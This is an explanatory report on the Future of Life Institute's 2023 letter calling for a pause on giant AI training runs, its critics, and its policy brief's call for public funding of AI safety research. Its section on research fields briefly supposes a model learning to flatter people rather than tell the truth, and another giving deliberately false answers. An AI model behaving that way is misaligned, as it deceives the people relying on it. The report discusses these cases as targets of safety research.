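# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and Its Call for Public Funding of AI Safety Research

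## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and who signed it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" in March 2023. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories did not agree to one. It also called for longer-term measures, including public funding for technical AI safety research, which is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. Three weeks later FLI expanded on these measures in a policy brief, "Policymaking in the Pause". More than 30,000 people have signed the letter, but the pause never took place.

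FLI dates from 2014. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and FLI's president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It focuses on technologies that it thinks could do harm on an extreme scale, chiefly AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about a week before the date on the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what should come next. Developers make such a model in a training run, in which they pass enormous amounts of text through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the years before the letter, developers had obtained better models largely by using more computing power, or "compute", on each run,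 so a limit on training runs looked like a way to limit how capable the next models would be.

### The requests

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. FLI asked whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It held that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such questions. OpenAI had recently written that independent review before training, and a limit on the growth of compute, might become important "at some point", and FLI argued that this point had arrived.

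FLI first asked for a six-month pause that would be public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is demanding for software. It is also much stricter than the precedent FLI cited in a footnote, a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that only rules out "unreasonable safety risk".

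FLI then asked developers to turn their research towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy, and to work with policymakers on seven governance measures:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
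- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- "robust public funding for technical AI safety research"
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

In its eight-word funding request, FLI gave no sum, named no government or agency to pay it, and did not specify which research it meant. It left those details to the brief.

FLI said the pause concerned only the few organisations able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, or for companies to withdraw products already on the market. It cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research on pathogens, and eugenics as precedents for holding back a technology.

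The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI offered an answer on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. This measure is practical because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. But FLI named no number, and OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4's training, so an outsider could not have worked out where the line lay. In the same document, FLI described the pause as applying to models "larger than GPT-4". A model's size is the count of its internal numbers, which differs from compute because a developer can train a smaller model for longer and use more computing power in total.

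### Authors and signatories

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI-focused non-governmental organisations and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. According to FLI's FAQ, the other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose name dominated the headlines. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The Musk Foundation was, however, a major donor to FLI.

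Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the best-known signatories were Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute attached to a copy of the letter in May 2023 also includes the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, the politician Andrew Yang, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It includes two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, and three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

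The number of signatories rose quickly at first. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, when the letter reached the wider press, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. The total had passed 20,000 when FLI published the brief on 12 April, stood at 27,565 on 5 May, and had reached 31,810 on FLI's page by August 2026. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote of over 30,000 signers on 31 March, which does not fit the other figures but may include submissions FLI had not yet checked.

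FLI had to check signatures because some of the early ones were fake. Vice found that people had signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, China's president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed in an email to Pirate Wires that the signatures from Altman and Bill Gates were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). FLI said someone had shared the letter on social media before its release date, which let pranksters sign it. It stopped displaying new names while it verified them, and then vouched for those at the top of the list.

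Some genuine signatories also had reservations. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. After signing, Mostaque tweeted that a six-month pause was not the best idea. FLI replied that it had never expected full agreement.

### Why experts signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, questioned early signatories for their course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 people, and others filled in a form.

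Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The respondents signed anyway to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to take notice, whether or not a pause followed.

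The respondents worried mostly about the near future. Job losses came up in most interviews, and respondents also mentioned misinformation, fraud, poorly paid data workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. None thought the free market alone could be trusted with AI, but they disagreed widely about how far to restrict its development. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while James Koppel, a software researcher, considered systems beyond GPT-4 unsafe to develop at all.

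Research funding barely comes up in these answers. Struckman and Kupiec sorted the respondents' proposals under regulation and cultural change, and neither category includes public money for safety research. The concern behind such funding does come up, though. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), called explainable AI "a really important thing to be pursued", and Struckman and Kupiec set his remark beside an estimate from TIME magazine that only 80 to 120 people worldwide worked full-time on alignment. The interviews therefore give some evidence that signatories wanted more of this research, but none that they signed to get governments to pay for it.

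Struckman and Kupiec stress that their sample is small and self-selected. About a quarter of the people they approached replied, and early signatories, many of whom FLI had invited personally, may differ from the thousands who signed later. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, a month after the letter appeared, when it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected a pause.

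### The distraction objection

The most persistent criticism came from researchers whose own work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is to a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four issued a joint statement against the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that AI is already causing harm through what people and companies do with automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fortune (2023) reported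 that Bender also distrusted FLI because of its association with longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to humanity's survival in the very long run.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the case in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on their blog AI Snake Oil. FLI feared floods of machine-made propaganda, the end of all jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. For each of these, Kapoor and Narayanan named a danger they thought FLI had overlooked: people trusting chatbots that are wrong, companies using artists' work without payment, and security holes in products already on sale. As an example of the first, the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with an automated tool. They wrote that long-term fears had "diverted resources" from these problems. Sarah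 Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, likewise said the letter drew attention away from regulation and enforcement that were needed immediately.

FLI denied that anyone had to choose between addressing AI's present harms and its future risks. Its FAQ called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers deeply concerning, and listed present-day measures FLI had supported, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Tegmark told Reuters that citing researchers meant only that those researchers endorsed the sentence in question. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was among those cited, stood by the letter.

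Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run from February to June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 1,500 British and the rest American. Participants in three treatment groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

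The alarming headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection held at this level, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives those results. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons; researchers usually want it below 0.05.

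| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change against control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

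Only one estimate suggests distraction, the fall in perceived impact in the second study. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not replicate it in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The evidence on individual readers is therefore against the objection, although each participant saw a handful of headlines once, which is very different from months of press coverage.

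The critics, however, were mostly talking about institutions. A survey respondent can rate two worries highly without giving up either, but a legislature has limited time for AI bills and a research agency has a fixed budget. An experiment on the public cannot show how officials divide that time or money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas do push documented harms out of view. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

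### Too vague, too partial, too timid

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's answer was the compute threshold, which could be measured in principle but not enforced without a number and a body to check it. AI Snake Oil doubted that any threshold would help. It argued that language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, that the know-how was already widespread, and that growth in model size no longer drove most of the gains in usefulness. It expected new abilities and risks to come from connecting existing models to other software. It noted that a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, in the same class as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop, and it preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection law. FLI's proposal covers little of this because it was aimed at the few developers working at the frontier.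 A pause on their largest training runs would not have affected the laptop model or the products built on GPT-4.

Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, which had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI that January, questioned how a pause would be coordinated. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters, as Pringle (2023) reported in *'It won't solve the challenges'*. He said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to, or why they should. His description of the letter was slightly off, since FLI had asked all key actors to stop together, with governments stepping in if they did not. FLI argued in its FAQ that the companies would like a pause but feared falling behind, so a joint public commitment would take the pressure off all of them. That explains why a company might welcome an agreement, but not who would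 convene one or what would happen to a company that broke it. Gates's question about other countries, above all China, became a standard political reply to the letter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he called the moratorium better than nothing. He argued that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that nobody could learn by trial and error because the first serious failure would be fatal. He thought that making such systems safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs with no exception for governments or militaries, a ceiling on training compute that would come down as methods improved, the tracking of every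 specialised chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not expect any government to adopt these measures.

The strength of his objection depends on the premise that superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which many of the letter's own signatories rejected. Bengio and FLI both accepted his narrower point that six months would not be enough. Bengio conceded it at FLI's press conference and added that "we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. FLI wrote in the FAQ that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and that the pause could help build the political will for them.

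## What did "Policymaking in the Pause" propose for research funding?

On 12 April 2023, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a 14-page brief for governments that set out its governance measures in more detail. The brief makes seven recommendations: independent auditing and certification, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaks of AI models, more funding for technical AI safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. FLI wanted governments to act on these whether or not the laboratories agreed to the pause, so the case for research funding does not depend on it.

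The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names only itself as author on its web page for the brief and lists no endorsers. It wrote that its recommendations largely reflected a consensus among AI policy experts, but cited no evidence for this. The brief opens with quotations from six experts, which a reader could mistake for endorsements. Catelijne Muller, who had advised the European Union on AI, objected to companies' secrecy about how they train their systems. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin thought the field was moving too quickly. Mostaque and Marcus spoke about the pause and the letter, and Russell called for sensible precautions. Bengio came closest to discussing research, since he wanted people to understand large systems better and make them more robust. None of the six mentioned public funding. The letter's signatories had signed a request for it, but as one item in a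 long list.

### The argument for public money

FLI recommended "a significant increase in public funding for technical AI safety research". It argued that the private sector under-invested in making AI safe and secure. Private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide were thought to work full-time on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions. Companies building the most powerful systems had also recently cut or abolished their "responsible AI" teams. In FLI's view, governments had not filled the gap because they mostly funded safety and ethics research on narrow applications. For example, the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had set up AI institutes in many disciplines, but according to FLI none worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful AI systems.

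The job cuts are the weakest part of this evidence. FLI conceded that they partly reflected layoffs across the technology industry. Responsible-AI teams also tend to work on issues such as bias and company policy, so a company could close one without losing any alignment researchers.

FLI said little about why companies would under-invest, beyond noting that competition rewards aggressive development over caution. The standard economic explanation is that a company pays the whole cost of its research but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a method for detecting when a model is giving deliberately false answers. If it published the method, rivals could use it for free, and many of the people the method protected would never be the company's customers. If the method were worth $50 million to society as a whole but only $6 million to the company,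 the company would lose $4 million by doing the research, and society would miss a net gain of $40 million if it didn't. Keeping the method secret would leave rivals' systems less safe. A government can take the full $50 million into account, which is also why governments pay for basic science.

The fear of falling behind, which FLI's FAQ had described as an obstacle to a pause, also discourages companies from moving staff and chips from products to safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Both articles are about the speed of development, not research budgets, but a company that fears slowing down has the same reason to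 limit what it spends on safety research.

The argument for public funding is weaker for research on reliability, which companies have their own reasons to study because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Companies have much less reason to study dangers that would fall mainly on other people, or that only future models would pose. FLI's fourth recommendation, on liability, would help with dangers to other people by making developers pay for the harm. It would not reward a company for knowledge that its rivals can use for free, but public funding could.

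### What the money would pay for

FLI named three fields of research. It defined each in general terms, and the questions here are illustrations of what a researcher might study.

- Alignment is the development of technical mechanisms that make AI systems learn and act in accordance with people's intentions and values. If developers train a model by rewarding answers that people like, how can they stop it from learning to flatter people instead of telling them the truth?
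- Robustness and assurance covers design features that help a system in a critical role work reliably in unexpected circumstances, and that let its operators evaluate how well it is working. Can a program that reads X-rays recognise that an image from an unfamiliar scanner is unlike its training data, and refer it to a doctor instead of guessing?
- Explainability and interpretability research looks for ways to make an opaque model report, in terms people can understand, the internal logic behind its output. When a model gives a reason for refusing someone a loan, did that reason actually determine the decision?

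These fields are broad. FLI counted a function as critical if it could materially affect the wellbeing or rights of individuals, communities or society, which includes credit scoring as well as power stations. Many academics already studied robustness and explainability for reasons that had little to do with advanced AI, and the estimate of 100 researchers excludes most of them. A government could therefore spend more on reliable image recognition, for example, and truthfully report that it had followed the recommendation without increasing the number of researchers covered by that estimate. The seventh recommendation also includes a separate request to fund research on tracing where digital content comes from.

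### A quarter of any national laboratory

FLI proposed that if governments created national AI laboratories, they should explicitly allocate at least 25% of the resources to technical AI safety projects. This was the only number in its funding request. Several people were proposing such laboratories at the time. James W. Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the British prime minister, had called for one in the UK. In the United States, a task force established by Congress had published a plan in January 2023 for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students shared access to computing power, data, training and support.

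FLI did not specify whether a quarter of "resources" meant a quarter of the total or a quarter of each kind. A laboratory with an annual budget of $400 million might spend $240 million on computing, $100 million on staff and user support, and $60 million on data. If the share applied to each kind, safety projects would get $60 million of computing, $25 million of support and $15 million of data. If it applied only to the total, the laboratory could meet the target by giving safety researchers all $100 million of support and no computing, which would be of little use to anyone who needs to run experiments on large models.

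The amount required under a percentage target also rises and falls with the budget. If the government cut the same laboratory's budget to $40 million, it could still meet the target with $10 million for safety, and if it never built the laboratory, it wouldn't have to spend anything on safety. FLI gave no reason for choosing 25%.

For the rest of its request, FLI named no sum, no agency to spend it and no deadline. It also gave no baseline, so nobody could tell whether an increase was "significant". An agency that raised its spending from $2 million to $4 million could say it had doubled its budget, although the extra money would pay for only a handful of researchers. A single sum may not have suited every government FLI was addressing, but it could have proposed a share of each country's research budget, as it did for national laboratories. The brief was more specific about national AI agencies,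 adopting a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek that listed the powers they should have.

### How many safety researchers are there?

FLI took its figure of about 100 researchers from TIME and wrote in a footnote that it was probably a lower bound. FLI also cited a much higher count there, but thought it too generous because it included everyone affiliated with organisations that do some safety work, whatever their jobs were.

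Later estimates suggest that FLI's figure was low. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the technical field had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, with another 500 people doing policy and other non-technical work. The same writer had estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022, three times FLI's figure for roughly the same period. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column, gives the count as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

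| Source | Period | Who is counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Early 2023 | Full-time AI safety researchers worldwide | About 100 |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | 2022 | Technical safety, full-time equivalents | About 300 |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | 2025 | Technical safety, full-time equivalents | About 600 |
| Mentat, citing Olson | Early 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four companies | About 373 |

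These figures are all estimates. The LessWrong writer checked organisations' team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers pointed out that one organisation appeared twice and that Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than listed. One noticed that the writer had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher. Olson's method is unknown, and her count may include people who work on policy or content moderation. The field is small by every estimate. By Olson's figures, safety staff made up about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

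This comparison of people with people is more informative than FLI's comparison of dollars with people. The ratio of $1 billion per researcher implied by FLI's figures means very little, because the $100 billion was investment in AI businesses of every kind, many of which only used AI in ordinary products. It also paid for chips, offices and sales staff as well as research. A fairer comparison would be between spending on safety researchers and total investment. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, an illustrative assumption, 100 of them would cost $50 million, or 0.05% of the investment, and 300 would cost $150 million, or 0.15%. FLI was probably right that safety received a tiny fraction of the money, even if its headcount was too low by a factor of three.

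FLI did not say how many researchers the field needs, and a small number may be enough. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one participant cited past technical projects to argue that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. Another replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

### Could the money do harm, or go to waste?

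Some critics think that safety research speeds up AI development, in which case public money could accelerate the race FLI wanted to slow. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind that people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to align AI systems, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which set off a commercial boom. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's early researchers of choosing work that significantly sped up AI and justifying it with flawed claims about safety. Another post there, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, includes the view that ideas about alignment, and the communities around them, played a substantial part in the founding of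 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These accusations mostly concern people who founded AI companies or worked in them. They have less force against a grant to a university group that studies how existing models work, and a public funder could refuse projects whose main result would be a stronger model. Such projects are hard to identify, because a researcher who finds out why a model fails has often also found out how to improve it. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) face a similar problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes slowing AI development by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. They propose that companies log all their computing work, and suggest where to draw the line between capabilities research and other research. They think their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing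 could keep the error to about 6%. A national laboratory with a 25% safety quota would need its own dividing line, which FLI did not offer. The objection would also matter less during a pause, when developers could not put new findings straight into a larger training run.

Another objection is that public money might do more good elsewhere, because companies and philanthropists now pay for much of this research. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, concluded that they already invested heavily in technical safety research and that policy advocacy was much more neglected, though he had not seriously estimated the sums. Companies also have better access to advanced models. Anthropic (2026) repeated its view that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems, which outside researchers often lack. A national laboratory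 could give them computing power but not access to a company's unreleased models.

Company funding has weakened FLI's picture of an almost empty field. It does not refute the economic argument, because a company can spend a great deal on safety and still spend less than would be best for everyone. Companies' total spending has also grown quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A safety budget could grow several times over and still shrink as a share of that spending.

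Companies can also change their priorities without outside approval. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at leading AI companies had publicly quit within days of each other in February 2026. Resignations do not prove that a company has cut its research, but outsiders have had few ways to check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the public needs more information, publishes figures on how it divides its computing power, and plans to let independent evaluators monitor those figures. Publicly funded researchers could study questions that no company wants to pay for, and publish the answers even if a company dislikes them.

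## How did governments and AI companies respond to the call for a pause?

No government imposed the pause, and AI companies did not pause voluntarily. Most officials who responded to the letter pointed to regulation they were already preparing. Hardly any mentioned public funding for safety research.

### Washington and the China objection

A reporter raised the letter at the White House on 30 March 2023, the day after it reached the wider press. In the transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of guidelines from October 2022, already addressed some of the challenges FLI had described. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate federal policy. When the reporter quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, Jean-Pierre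 referred to the same process. She took no position on a pause and did not mention research funding.

Most of Congress was quiet about the letter. According to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, even Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI that month, had not yet commented. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told TechTarget that governments should upgrade the work they had already begun instead of starting a new regime.

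Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, told Fox News that a pause could put the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage" unless China showed evidence of stopping too. Politicians have repeated this objection ever since. Rounds acknowledged that FLI's proposal would let companies keep improving existing systems, but doubted that anyone could enforce the pause on rival countries. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, likewise expected adversaries and profit-seekers to keep developing AI during a pause.

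Other Republicans disagreed with them. Representative Brian Mast of Florida told Fox News that he agreed with Musk about putting on the brakes. Senators JD Vance, a Republican who later became vice president, and Michael Bennet, a Democrat, said they were inclined to trust Musk and Wozniak when the two urged caution. These lawmakers talked about speed, security and China, and two of Mast's House colleagues talked about data privacy, but none of them discussed research funding.

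In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to the China objection that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. The first point holds only if the leading American laboratories were more than six months ahead and the pause ended on time. FLI did not estimate their lead, and it had asked for a pause of at least six months. The reply also doesn't quite address Rounds's worry about losing part of a lead. If American companies were 18 months ahead, a six-month halt would leave them 12 months ahead, and a senator concerned with national security could reasonably count that as a loss. FLI's second point persuades only someone who already thinks the next models might be uncontrollable. A government that expects them to be manageable and militarily useful has good reason to want them first.

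FLI's leaders later offered a better argument. In an interview for *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark called the China problem "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He pointed out that China had cracked down harder on its technology companies than the United States had, and argued that the Communist Party was terrified of a company building something that could overthrow it. Aguirre told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow AI releases if they wanted to. Both arguments show that Beijing can restrain its companies, but they give much less reason to think it would join an agreement with Washington. Approving a chatbot for sale is also a different power from halting a training run.

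### Brussels, UNESCO and London

European legislators gave the letter a more detailed answer. In a statement of 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament from five political groups responded to it by name. They included Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence. The 12 disagreed with some of FLI's "more alarmist statements" but accepted what they called the letter's core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. This was a generous reading, since the letter mainly asked for a moratorium, which the members noted but did not endorse.

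The 12 lawmakers' own proposals were about rules and diplomacy. The draft AI Act dealt with specific high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and they promised to add rules for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. They asked the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and President Biden to convene a global summit, and urged all countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint. They also told companies to increase their safety work substantially, but did not propose that governments pay for any of it.

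UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the publicity around the letter to promote its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states had endorsed in November 2021. Fox News reported on 30 March that UNESCO had called on countries to implement the Recommendation immediately. FLI counted this as an early success and wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter", but UNESCO's appeal was for ethical rules and regulation, not a pause or money for safety research.

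The British government was less receptive. When asked in Parliament to respond to the letter, the technology minister Paul Scully first mentioned doubts about some signatures and complaints from researchers whose work FLI had cited. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) also noted that the letter was not expressly aimed at the UK "or any other government". FLI had named no country, but it had asked governments in general to step in. Scully then said that Britain's plans for regulation, including a central team to monitor future risks, aligned with FLI's calls to action. The government had published those plans on 29 March, the day news of the letter broke, so the letter had not influenced them.

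Another question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, was whether Britain would seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. The Foreign Office expressed general support for international collaboration but mentioned no plan to seek a pause. Of these early responses, Scully's came closest to addressing research funding, because he mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce. But he said its purpose was to strengthen British capability and did not mention safety research.

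### What the companies did

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to the letter on 13 April 2023, speaking by video link at an MIT event. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of it and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. He also thought FLI lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, as quoted by Gizmodo, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. He thought FLI had ignored the safety problems of what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, which connect the model to the internet and other software.

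In May, Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months. If OpenAI kept to that, it did not train GPT-5 during the six months FLI had asked for. This still was not the pause the letter called for, because OpenAI had set the schedule for its own reasons, made no binding commitment, and gave outsiders no way to check. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded in February, from Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5 was already in training, but Altman said otherwise. Meanwhile, Google was developing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to be the company's most powerful AI system to date.

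In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* conceded that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

### FLI's verdicts and its sceptics

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and that he was overwhelmed by the letter's success in doing so. The Senate had held hearings, and politicians had become comfortable raising the subject. His account deserves some suspicion because he gave it after the deadline had passed, particularly since the letter had demanded a verifiable halt and government enforcement. The MIT students' interviews lend him some support, since many signatories had said in the spring that they signed to get attention, though they were speaking for themselves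 and not for FLI.

Six months later, Aguirre (2024) was less satisfied, writing in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure for still larger models. He applauded three government actions: Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results; the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit promised to cooperate; and the AI Act. But he considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned. He also repeated the call for public funding of technical safety research, and named no government that had answered it. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the six-month anniversary, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), had not mentioned that request. In the same release, Marcus was more pessimistic than either Tegmark or Aguirre, saying there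 had been lots of talk and "photo opportunities" but no new laws.

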